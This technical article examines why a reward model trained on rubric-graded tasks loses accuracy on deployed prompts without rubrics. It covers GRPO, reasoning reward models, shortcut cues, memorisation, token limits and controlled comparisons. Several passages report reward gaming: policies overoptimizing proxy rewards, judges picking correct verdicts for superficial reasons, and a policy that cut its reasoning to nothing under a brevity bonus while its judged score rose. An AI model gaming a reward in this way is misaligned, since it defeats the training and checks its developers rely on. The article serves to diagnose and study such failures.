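# Diagnosing a reward model that works on rubric tasks and fails on deployed prompts

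## Reward models, rubrics and GRPO

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks another model's responses during training. Developers use reward models in the later stages of training large language models. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large corpus, and developers then adjust it by reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses and receives a number, called the reward, for each one. It becomes more likely to write the kind of responses that earned high rewards.

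A short program can sometimes supply the reward, for example by running test cases on a piece of code or comparing the answer to a sum with the known answer. But a patient's question about a treatment has many acceptable answers, and no program can pick them out. For questions like that, developers have mostly relied on human comparisons. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the predictions.

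A policy can overoptimize such a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They found that as a policy's score from a smaller model increased, its score from the large model rose at first and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the policy's divergence from its starting point or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller.

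### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, used to grade a response. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics passed from educational measurement into the testing of language models, and then into their training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for using rubrics in training because preference-based reward models tend to rely on response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases, and need a great many comparisons. A rubric written for the question specifies what a good answer contains and, unlike a right-or-wrong check, allows partial credit.

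For example, one question in their medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (blood pH 7.05, base deficit 40 mEq/L). The usual formula, 0.3 × body weight × base deficit, gives 780 mEq. The reference answer is about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. So a response can get the arithmetic right and still recommend a harmful dose.

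Before training, a strong language model read each question together with its reference answer and wrote a rubric. The one for this question has seven items. During training the policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A judge, meaning a language model that grades responses, then read each response alongside the rubric. (A judge whose scores serve as the reward is a training judge; here it was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.) In the simplest version the judge decides for each criterion whether the response meets it, and the reward is a weighted share:

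reward = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

This example uses three of the seven items, which check whether the response applies the formula correctly (weight 5), recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours (weight 5), and explains why only a partial correction is safe at first (weight 4). The weights total 14. The four responses below are invented, and the last column previews the next step.

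| Invented response | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: works out 780 mEq, recommends 150, explains why | all three | 14/14 = 1.00 | +1.28 |
| B: works out 780 mEq, recommends 150, gives no reason | formula, dose | 10/14 = 0.71 | +0.52 |
| C: works out 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it | formula | 5/14 = 0.36 | −0.43 |
| D: says only that a doctor should decide | none | 0/14 = 0.00 | −1.38 |

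Response C, the dangerous one, outscores D. The full rubric penalizes responses that ignore the risk of overcorrection, but this penalty has a weight of only 1. A rubric is also a proxy, with weights that someone has to choose.

Splitting the grade into criteria also makes the total less noisy. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a judge whose errors on the separate criteria are independent and equally large. Under its formula, a total with weights of 5, 5 and 4 has about a third of the error variance of a single criterion. The errors don't cancel if the judge makes the same mistake on every criterion or on every response.

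Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10. This version produced the best policies overall, but it makes faults harder to diagnose later because the judge weighs the criteria internally and gives no score for each one.

In one comparison, a policy trained with a judge that gave only 1-to-10 ratings scored 23.9% on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Policies scored 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer and 35.9% when it had a rubric derived from that answer. HealthBench is itself graded by rubric, which may favor policies trained with rubrics, but in a separate experiment the method also did better than 1-to-10 ratings alone on multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question because, according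 to the paper, generic criteria miss what a particular prompt requires. Later work such as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also studies reinforcement learning in domains without checkable answers.

### What GRPO does with the rewards

The rewards now have to change the policy. Gunjal and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. GRPO compares each response with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update makes a response more or less likely:

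advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the invented example, the mean reward is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.38. Response A scores 0.48 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.48 ÷ 0.38, or about +1.28 when calculated from the unrounded values. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It therefore moves the policy towards A and, less strongly, B, and away from C and D, with the strongest push away from D. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so A's explanation and its opening pleasantries are reinforced equally. Two further terms keep the policy from moving too far. One limits the size of each update, and the other penalises distance from a reference copy of the model.

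An advantage measures how a response compares with the others in its group. If all sixteen responses are poor, the least poor still gets a positive advantage. If all sixteen receive the same reward, there is nothing to learn from the prompt, and implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation has other side effects, which matter once the rewards contain errors. Older methods trained a second network to predict how well a response should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which avoids the need for that network but requires more responses per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per prompt.

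The policy learns about medicine here only from those few differences between scores. It never receives the rubric, the reference answer or the judge's comments.

### Reward models that reason first

The judge in this example was a general-purpose model that followed a prompt. Developers can also train models specifically for grading, and these differ in what they output. The older kind outputs only a score. To build one, developers take a language model and replace the part that produces the next word with a layer that produces the score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the score comes without a reason, and that the change of task can damage what the language model had learned, so that it handles unfamiliar data less well.

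Generative reward models keep the ability to write and use it to express their judgments. A reasoning reward model is a generative reward model that writes out extended reasoning before giving its verdict. Several groups trained such models in 2025, using two sources of instruction.

One method is imitation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, began with pairs of responses in which the better one was labelled. They asked a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to explain why the labelled response was better, and trained their own model to reproduce the explanations. About 8,700 examples were enough for the versions built on ordinary instruction-following models. JudgeLM, an earlier judge, learned from scores and explanations written by GPT-4. According to the RM-R1 paper, a model that learns only by imitation often overfits to patterns in its examples.

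The other source is reinforcement learning on the verdict. The reward model reads a pair of responses, reasons, and names a winner, earning +1 if the winner matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. RM-R1 adds this stage after imitation, because the team found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the model's full reasoning ability. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses no examples of judging and trains only on the verdict, but it starts from models that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, starts from ordinary Llama models and uses 22,000 synthetic pairs. Judges often favour a response because of its position, so J1 earns a reward only if its verdict is correct in both orders. The team also trained a version that scores one response at a time, which is closer to what GRPO needs.

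All three projects used GRPO for this stage. Developers can therefore use GRPO twice in producing one policy, first to train the reward model on labelled pairs and then to train the policy, with the finished reward model scoring its responses.

*Reward Reasoning Model* compares judges that reason before answering with judges trained on the same data to answer immediately. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a standard set of labelled pairs, the 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned first was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 90.9% for its counterpart. On the harder chat questions, it scored lower than its counterpart, at 81.1% against 85.1%. Their scores over the whole benchmark were less than a point apart. Written reasoning seems to help with problems that need working out, but it doesn't guarantee better judgment elsewhere.

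In this second kind of training, the reward depends only on the verdict. A model that checks the dose, the arithmetic and the explanation earns +1 for picking the right response, and so does a model that looks briefly at the dose and guesses. Training therefore preserves careful reasoning only to the extent that it makes verdicts on the training tasks more accurate.

### When the rubric is missing

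A developer can apply the same training to rubric tasks, in which the reward model receives a prompt, a response and a rubric, and learns to grade as a reference grader would. Suppose the trained model is accurate on these tasks, and the developer then uses it on deployed prompts, which are the prompts it scores after its own training. Many of these have no rubric, because someone would have to write one for each.

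The bicarbonate question is much harder to grade without the rubric. With the rubric, the reward model only has to check whether the response recommends about 150 mEq, which a careful reader with no medical training could do. Without it, the reward model has to recognise that the obvious formula gives an unsafe first dose, give that more weight than tidy arithmetic, and then check what the response recommends. Its training tasks supplied the list of things to check, which it now has to produce itself. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes a related weakness of model judges, which struggle to evaluate responses to prompts they could not solve themselves. This weakness is hidden when a rubric is supplied.

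Some training set-ups give the grader more than a rubric. Bhattarai and colleagues gave their judge both the rubric and the passage from the scientific document that each question was based on, and gave the policy neither. They liken the judge to an examiner with an answer key. Their judge was a fixed, prompted model, but a reward model trained to grade under these conditions would have had little need to learn the subject.

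Reward models can practise writing their own rubrics. RM-R1 classifies each prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a rubric, with weights and a justification, before comparing the responses. For mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, it first solves the problem itself. J1 learned to outline its own criteria during training. Neither model had a ready-made rubric, so their good results are weak evidence about a reward model that always had one.

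No published study seems to have measured directly whether a reward model reasons less thoroughly on deployed prompts than on rubric tasks. The closest is an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, who took answers that practitioners had approved, made worse versions through controlled edits, and had judge models of several sizes score both. Every judge picked out the better answer more often with the rubric than without it, and the smallest judges gained most. This shows that grading is harder without a rubric. But the judges were off-the-shelf models following a prompt, so the experiment did not test whether training on rubrics leaves a reward model worse at grading without them, or merely no better.

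The responses change as well as the prompts. As the policy learns, it produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and Pan and colleagues note that the reward model must then extrapolate. *DeepSeekMath* had already warned that an old reward model may stop being good enough for the current policy, and it tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer output, mixed with 10% of older data. The generalisation gap, meaning the drop in accuracy from rubric tasks to deployed prompts, can therefore have causes other than the missing rubric, which is only the most obvious one.

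## Why a reward model may reason less on unfamiliar prompts

A reward model may carry out fewer checks on deployed prompts than on rubric tasks for several reasons. It may never have learned to choose the checks itself, or it may have learned to reach the right verdict without them. It may put the prompt in the wrong category and then follow the wrong procedure. It may have learned to reason carefully in response to the layout of the training tasks, which deployed prompts lack. Training may also have favoured short reasoning in general. Several of these causes can affect the same model, and they need different fixes.

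Researchers have studied missing criteria and superficial cues directly in judges and reward models. But the most striking experiments on layout and on pressure for brevity used policies, so applying those results to reward models is an inference.

### The rubric supplied the checks

Rubric tasks give a model no practice at choosing criteria, which seems to be harder than applying them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that write their own rubrics with judges given rubrics written by experts. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses and favours difficult cases, such as pairs in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. The experts wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses.

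Accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with the experts' rubrics. Extra computation at grading time helped judges with an expert rubric but did little for those that had written their own. According to the paper, models are good at checking explicit instructions and poor at working out unstated requirements. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the prompt mentions neither. The danger in the bicarbonate question is also unstated.

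Similarly, *SoK* (2026), a review of research on automatically grading legal answers, reports that generated rubrics have fallen short of expert ones in comparisons so far. But those rubrics were generated without a reference solution, which may be the part that matters. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no measurable change when judges kept the official answer but lost the detailed criteria and scoring levels. On the five questions that clearly separated stronger writers from weaker ones, the spread between writers' scores was a median of 114% of its original size. For the bicarbonate question, this would mean that most of the rubric's benefit comes from "about 150 mEq, because rapid correction is dangerous".

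As with the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, none of this isolates the effect of training on supplied rubrics. To attribute the failure to that training, a developer would have to compare the reward model with the model it started from. If both miss the same requirements on deployed prompts, rubric training failed to teach the skill of finding them. If the starting model catches more of them, training weakened that skill.

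If the reward model fails on deployed prompts because it lacks a checklist, its accuracy should fall most on prompts with unstated requirements and only slightly on problems it can solve itself. Supplying a good rubric for a deployed prompt should recover most of the lost accuracy.

### A cheap cue can earn the same reward

If training rewards only the verdict, and a simpler feature of the responses predicts the correct one, training does little to encourage a reward model to use a checklist, even if it can write one.

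Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They started from human comparisons that came with written explanations, and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate, concrete reasons. A judge then listed its own reasons for the same comparison, and another language model matched the two lists. Each of the judge's reasons could count only once, which stops one vague remark from matching everything. The resulting score is the rationale consistency:

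rationale consistency = matched human reasons ÷ all human reasons, averaged over the comparisons

In one of their examples, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both choose the response that people preferred. o3's reasons include that the other response exceeds the limit and never names the product, and they match three of the four reasons people gave. o3-mini's reasons include the winner's emojis and its label "Under 100 Characters". It never checks the length, and none of its reasons match the human ones.

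Across the whole test the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached only about 0.4. Some of this shortfall may be harmless, since a judge can have a good reason that no annotator wrote down. A reason the judge lists may also have had no effect on its verdict, and checking that takes a separate kind of test.

When the team trained generative reward models on verdicts alone, rationale consistency declined. They then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the model's reasons matched the human ones, so a correct verdict with no valid reason earned nothing. With this reward, rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%, and accuracy was 3 points higher on one benchmark and 7 points higher on another than with verdict-only training. These results are the best evidence that rewarding only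 the verdict can make a reward model's reasoning worse, although the test data were not deployed prompts.

#### What reward models memorise

Which cues do reward models pick up? Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied the older kind of reward model, which outputs only a number. They trained the same model on 25 different subsets of a preference dataset. Each pair of responses was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five, which allowed a direct comparison:

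memorisation = probability of ranking the pair correctly after training on it − probability of ranking it correctly without having trained on it

In a hypothetical example, if models rank a pair correctly with probability 0.9 after seeing it and 0.4 without seeing it, the pair's memorisation score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

The feature of the pairs that best predicted these scores was how much users had preferred the winner. The models tended to memorise easy pairs, although the close calls were the ones that needed memorising. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the next strongest predictor was which model had written each response. The reward models never received the names, so they must have picked up on differences in style. In a second dataset, where one model wrote all the responses to a prompt, memorisation was high for raters who had joined in a particular recruitment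 wave. Neither the source model nor the recruitment wave has much to do with whether a response is good.

But the reward models relied on length more for pairs they had not seen in training than for pairs they had. They had memorised many of the exceptions, such as very brief answers that users liked, and on unseen pairs they went back to preferring the longer and more compliant response. So a reward model can seem to judge responses well on its training data and still depend on a crude rule on other data.

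These associations are not presented as causes. The main experiments used a model with only a billion parameters, although a more limited repeat with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Nobody has run the same analysis on reasoning reward models. Written reasoning might expose a bad cue, or it might only give a plausible justification for a verdict the cue had already determined.

#### Where the score comes from

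The way a model produces its score also affects which cues it learns. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs that can share the same starting model, data and training objective. An explicit reward model has a separate scoring layer, which reads the network's internal representation of the whole prompt and response. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score is the change in how likely the language model is to write the response:

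implicit reward = β × ln(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under a reference model)

Here β is a fixed scaling factor. The implicit design is convenient because any language model can serve as its own reward model, but earlier studies found that it generalises worse.

Razin and colleagues ruled out one explanation by showing that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. They trained implicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The models were right on 99.3% of test comparisons but could not produce a single correct route.

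The better explanation lies in how each design learns from an example. Suppose training raises the score of a chosen response and lowers that of a rejected one. If the internal representations stay fixed, the score that an explicit model gives to some new response changes in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is the internal representation, a long list of numbers, and the dot is a measure of how well two such lists align. Representations tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response gains too. In an implicit model the change also depends on the exact words. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so making "certainly" more likely at some point can make "sure" less likely. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one.

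The team tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the team paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

In larger experiments, the explicit models again did better on paraphrased and translated responses. But when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well or better. So the design of the score helps explain why a reward model does badly when the wording changes, but not why it does badly on new subjects. The main conclusions about explicit models also held for judges whose score is the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is good.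 A reasoning reward model is closer to these judges than to an implicit reward model, so it probably doesn't have such an extreme problem with paraphrases.

If the reward model does worse on deployed prompts because it relies on superficial cues, changing a cue while keeping the content the same should change its verdict. This should also happen on rubric tasks wherever the cue and the rubric disagree.

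### Sorting the prompt into the wrong category

Some reward models classify a prompt before grading it, and a mistake in classification can affect the rest of the grading. RM-R1, the reasoning reward model from Chen and colleagues, first outputs a label of chat or reasoning. It then drafts a rubric for chat prompts or solves the problem itself for reasoning prompts.

RM-R1's instructions classify mathematics, code and questions that need specialist knowledge as reasoning, and factual conversation, rewriting and safety as chat. A medical question can fit both categories. If RM-R1 classified the bicarbonate question as chat, it might write a rubric that gives too much weight to clarity. Classifying it as reasoning could be worse, because the model might calculate 780 mEq from the usual formula, treat that as the correct answer, and prefer the dangerous response.

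The sorting step helped a little in experiments that added parts of the method one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 85.8% on RewardBench before any parts were added.

| Training and instructions | RewardBench average | Reasoning questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| With self-written rubrics | 90.1% | 94.2% |
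| With sorting into chat and reasoning | 90.8% | 96.3% |
| With imitation of stronger models first (full RM-R1) | 91.4% | 95.2% |

Sorting prompts into categories raised accuracy by about two points on reasoning questions but lowered it from 93.0% to 92.3% on ordinary chat. These results measure the effect of sorting on a familiar benchmark, not how often RM-R1 would put an unfamiliar prompt in the wrong category.

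Chen and colleagues also report that a model trained by reinforcement learning alone often favoured superficial features. In their one example, a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the model weighted relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, but not accuracy. It chose a tidy list that included symptoms not typical of the disease. The full RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other response.

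This case is weaker evidence of a sorting error than it first appears, because both models classified the question as chat. They followed the same procedure but wrote different rubrics, so the failure has more to do with choosing criteria. If a sorting error were the cause, correcting the category alone should correct the verdict. This is easy to test with RM-R1 because its output includes the category. Other reward models may make a similar choice without writing it down.

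### Careful reasoning tied to the look of the task

A model that can reason carefully may do so only when the task looks like its training data. Two experiments from 2026 show that this can happen in policies, though neither involved a reward model.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built the problem into a small language model. They began each easy multiple-choice science question with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", then trained the model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After this training, the model responded as each character about half the time.

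The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model settled on Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the questions were the same. Reinforcement learning on label B had the opposite effect. The model was able to answer the questions throughout, and training only changed which behaviour it used. The team saw the same pattern in larger models and when two different question sets replaced the labels.

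A rubric could act as this kind of label. If a reward model began with two habits, checking carefully when it sees a rubric and skimming when it doesn't, training on rubric tasks would never correct the second. But Barzdukas and colleagues created their two behaviours deliberately, so their result shows that training can select between such habits, but not how often ordinary models have them to begin with.

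In the other experiment, the dependence appeared without anyone deliberately introducing it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to work backwards from a short program's output to inputs that would produce it. Each output had several valid inputs. As an invented example, suppose a program replaces every digit with its remainder after division by 5 and outputs 33. Each 3 must have come from a 3 or an 8, so the possible inputs are 33, 38, 83 and 88.

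Pang and Wang call this approach derivation. Settling the first digit cuts the 100 possible two-digit inputs to 20. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole inputs and test them, but each wrong guess removes only one possibility.

The model learned to derive its answers, and did so in 85% of its attempts on new programs of the kind it was trained on, with about 90% accuracy. The researchers then made the problems harder by asking for more solutions, using longer outputs, doing both, or choosing programs whose outputs differed in length from their inputs. On the last three kinds of problem, the model derived its answers in less than 50% of its attempts. Its accuracy dropped to 6% when the lengths differed.

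In most failures, the model kept guessing until it ran out of tokens, so a token count would have made its worst reasoning look thorough. The model also seemed to choose its strategy early. A simple classifier could predict the strategy better than chance from the model's internal activations at the very start of its reasoning, before it had analysed the program.

Pang and Wang remedied this by mixing in an equal number of problems with exactly one solution. The model then used derivation almost twice as often on the harder tests and was much more accurate, even though the added problems were further from the test problems and not clearly harder. With three such problems for every original one, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate, because it made more mistakes in carrying out the strategy.

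Their results also complicate the argument about shortcut cues, because the model learned a sound strategy for the training problems even though it was rewarded only for its final answers. Pang and Wang show mathematically that GRPO, averaged over many attempts, gives more credit to steps that raise the chance of success more. The risk in rewarding only the verdict is therefore greatest when a shortcut works nearly as well as careful reasoning.

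If a reward model depends on layout, its reasoning should change when only the layout changes. Formatting a deployed prompt like a rubric task, with headings and weights but no useful criteria, should then bring back some of the checks.

### Pressure for short traces

A model's written reasoning, or trace, takes time and money to produce, so developers often limit its length or reward brevity. The harm this does may not show up on rubric tasks, where the reward model has a list of criteria and can go straight to checking them. Without the list, it also has to work out the criteria, which requires a longer trace. A length that is sufficient for rubric tasks could therefore be too short for deployed prompts. This is an inference, because the available experiments varied length without comparing the two kinds of task.

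Chen and colleagues trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter reward model with reasoning limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and tested each version with the same limit used in its training. Accuracy over three benchmarks rose as the limit increased.

In a more dramatic case, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model policy trained against a judge that was shown its answers but not its reasoning. When the team added a bonus for the shortest trace, the average trace fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved. A reward for staying near a target length still shortened traces by 60% and lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition by more than 25 points. The team eventually penalised only traces that exceeded a generous limit.

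Their judge's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, fell from 88.3% to 83.7% when its output was capped at 4,096 tokens. The cap cut off some outputs before they reached a verdict. Counting these as wrong would make the judge seem worse at comparing responses, even if its reasoning had been sound up to that point.

Shorter limits don't always make reasoning worse, either. When Pang and Wang cut their limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 during training, the model used derivation more often, as they had predicted. Guessing takes a lot of tokens, so a tight limit makes it less rewarding. The effect probably depends on whether the shallow approach takes fewer tokens than careful reasoning. For a reward model, it often would, since noticing that one response is longer takes almost no reasoning.

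If the token limit is the cause, raising it should restore the missing checks. But a model that has learned to stop early may not use the extra tokens, so a higher limit can fix truncated outputs while the model still tends to stop early.

### A judge that coped with a new format

Reward models don't always fail when the format changes. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained an image judge called MT-RL-Judge on several tasks at once, such as deciding whether an image was safe or matched its description. Each training task involved a single image and a yes-or-no answer. The team then tested the judge on a format absent from its training, in which it had to pick which of two images was safer or better matched the description.

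They compared it with the original untrained model and with a supervised judge trained on the same tasks to reproduce the human labels. The scores below are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each possible answer equal weight.

| Judge | Safety, one image (training format) | Safety, pairs (new format) | Match to description, pairs (new format) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 72.78 | 73.07 | 59.41 |
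| Supervised | 89.49 | 49.40 | 55.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.22 | 82.23 | 60.59 |

The supervised judge was the best of the three on single-image safety and the worst on pairs, where it scored well below the model it started from. A developer who tested only in the training format would have chosen it. The judge trained by reinforcement learning scored only about three points lower on pairs than on single images, although the two safety tests used different images and so are not strictly comparable.

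This counts against the idea that verdict-based training must tie a judge to its training format. The training here rewarded correct answers and following the required output structure, but not the quality of the reasoning. Training on several tasks may have helped, since no single layout could become the judge's cue to reason carefully.

The result is limited evidence about rubrics because the test changed only the form of the question. The standard of safety or accuracy stayed the same, and the test didn't remove a checklist that the judge had relied on. The judge trained by reinforcement learning also reasoned in writing before it answered, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the reasoning. This judge scored only about one point higher than the untrained model on matching images to descriptions.

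### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can account for the same wrong verdict. A reward model that misses the danger in the bicarbonate question might lack the relevant criterion, prefer the neater response, or have stopped reasoning too soon. Changing one thing at a time better indicates which explanations apply. The tests in the table are inferences from the experiments above, and a model with more than one fault may respond to several of them.

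| Possible cause | Observation that would set it apart | Where the main evidence comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model never learned to choose its own checks | A good rubric restores accuracy on deployed prompts, but an empty rubric in the same layout does not | Judges with and without expert rubrics |
| A cheap cue predicts the verdict | The verdict changes with length, formatting or style when the content stays the same, including on rubric tasks | Generative and number-only reward models |
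| The model sorts the prompt into the wrong category | Correcting the category, with no added criteria, corrects the verdict | One reward model, with no direct measurement of sorting errors |
| Careful reasoning depends on the training layout | Putting a deployed prompt into the training layout, with no added criteria, brings the checks back | Policies |
| Training or a token limit favours short traces | More room for reasoning brings the checks back while the prompt stays the same | Reward models under different token limits, and policies |

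## Setting up the comparison between training tasks and deployed prompts

When a reward model does well on rubric tasks but badly in deployment, the two accuracy figures alone don't explain the difference. To find the cause, the developer needs to define the gap in a way that treats the prompts, the rubric and the responses as separate factors, and then run a test that changes one factor at a time.

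Each item the reward model grades has three parts: a prompt x, a rubric c (blank if there is none), and a response y, or a pair of responses if the model compares them. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the reference verdict, which people or stronger models supply and which never serves as a reward. For any distribution P of such items,

accuracy(P) = probability that the verdict is correct on an item (x, c, y) drawn from P

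generalisation gap = accuracy(P for rubric tasks) − accuracy(P for deployed prompts)

P is a joint distribution, which means that it covers combinations of prompt, rubric and response:

P(x, c, y) = P(x) × P(c given x) × P(y given x)

Here P(x) describes which prompts occur, P(c given x) describes whether a prompt has a rubric and what the rubric contains, and P(y given x) describes what the policy writes. The response depends only on the prompt because the policy is not given the rubric.

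The prompt, the rubric and the responses can all change when the reward model is deployed. In training, it might have graded the bicarbonate question with a seven-item rubric and responses from an older model. In deployment, it might get a question about a child's fever, no rubric, and responses from a policy that has since learned to write longer answers. If its accuracy falls, any of these changes could be the cause.

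It is easy to change two things at once by mistake. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that training raised a policy's average score by 0.039 when graded by the judge that had supplied the rewards, but by only 0.023 when graded by a second judge. The second judge graded freshly generated responses, so, as the paper points out, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the judge. The smaller gain could come from the new responses or from the policy having learned what the first judge rewards.

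### Choosing the deployed prompts

The simplest approach is for the developer to draw prompts at random from those the reward model actually scores. In policy training, this means drawing them in the proportions the training run uses. The measured accuracy is then an average over the verdicts the policy learns from.

A random sample of traffic gives little information about rare prompts. If questions about drug doses make up 2% of traffic, 500 random prompts will include about ten of them. A developer can instead sample by risk, taking more of the prompts where a wrong verdict would do the most harm. Sampling by topic, with a quota for each subject, shows whether the drop in performance is general or confined to a few areas.

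Both methods distort the average, which the developer can correct by weighting each group by its share of traffic:

accuracy on traffic = sum over groups of (share of traffic × accuracy in the group)

In a hypothetical sample of 500 questions, the reward model is 55% accurate on the 100 about dosing and 85% accurate on the other 400. Its unweighted accuracy is 79%. If dosing questions are weighted by their share of deployed prompts, 2%, its accuracy is 0.02 × 55 + 0.98 × 85 = 84.4%. The weighted figure describes ordinary use better, but the 55% accuracy on dosing questions may matter more.

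Prompts differ in more than topic. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided real English-language chatbot prompts by date, type of user and region. They compared the groups with MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two collections of text, where values near 0 mean the collections are very different. The average score was 0.54 between prompts from different periods and only 0.05 between prompts from different regions.

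They also trained small language models on prompts and responses from one group and tested them on another. GPT-4o compared each model with a counterpart whose training data included the tested group. The models trained without that group's data lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the groups were different types of user. These models were policies, so the figures don't predict how much accuracy a reward model would lose. The results do suggest recording when each prompt arrived and what kind of user sent it, since a sample from last year's early adopters may not represent current use.

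The training side of the comparison also needs prompts that the reward model wasn't trained on, drawn from the same source as the rubric tasks. Otherwise the measured gap between the two sides will include the effect of memorisation.

### Changing one thing at a time

The rubric is the easiest part to vary. The developer has the reward model grade the same responses to a prompt once with a rubric and once without, and keeps everything else the same. Someone has to write rubrics for the deployed prompts, but only for those in the sample. These rubrics should be as good as the training rubrics, because otherwise a difference in rubric quality will look like a difference between prompts.

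The instructions about reasoning also need to stay the same across the comparison. Zhang and colleagues' RubricBench, which showed the advantage of expert rubrics, also tested judges with no rubric, but those judges gave verdicts without any written reasoning. The result therefore combines the effects of removing the rubric and removing the reasoning. The paper's comparison between self-written and expert rubrics doesn't have this problem.

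The standard of correctness also has to stay the same. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people scored the same answers to cultural questions under different rubrics. Agreement between judges and people was 88% of the agreement among the people under a rubric about task quality, but only 58% and 66% under two more subjective rubrics. A rubric can therefore change what graders are judging as well as help them judge it. If the reference graders follow the rubric in one condition and their own taste in the other, part of the measured loss will come from the graders. Each item should have one reference verdict, used both with and without the rubric.

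To vary only the responses, the developer keeps the prompts and rubrics fixed and compares responses from the model that supplied the training data with responses from the current policy, which may change during a run. Varying only the prompts is harder, because a response about bicarbonate can't answer a question about a tenancy agreement. The developer can instead generate responses to both sets of prompts with the same model and sampling settings, and choose pairs the same way.

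*Reward Auditor* (2025) similarly tests reward models on altered prompts and altered responses separately, with five kinds of each.

Testing prompts and responses separately can still miss an effect that depends on the combination of the two. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes an unusual case in which the response could stay the same while the prompt changed. Two versions of each prompt differed only in a demographic detail, such as whether a person was white or black. A reward model scored each response under both versions and gave higher scores on average under the white version. The difference averaged 0.331 points for responses originally written for the white version and 0.153 for those written for the black version. If changing the prompt added a fixed amount to the score, the two figures would have been the same.

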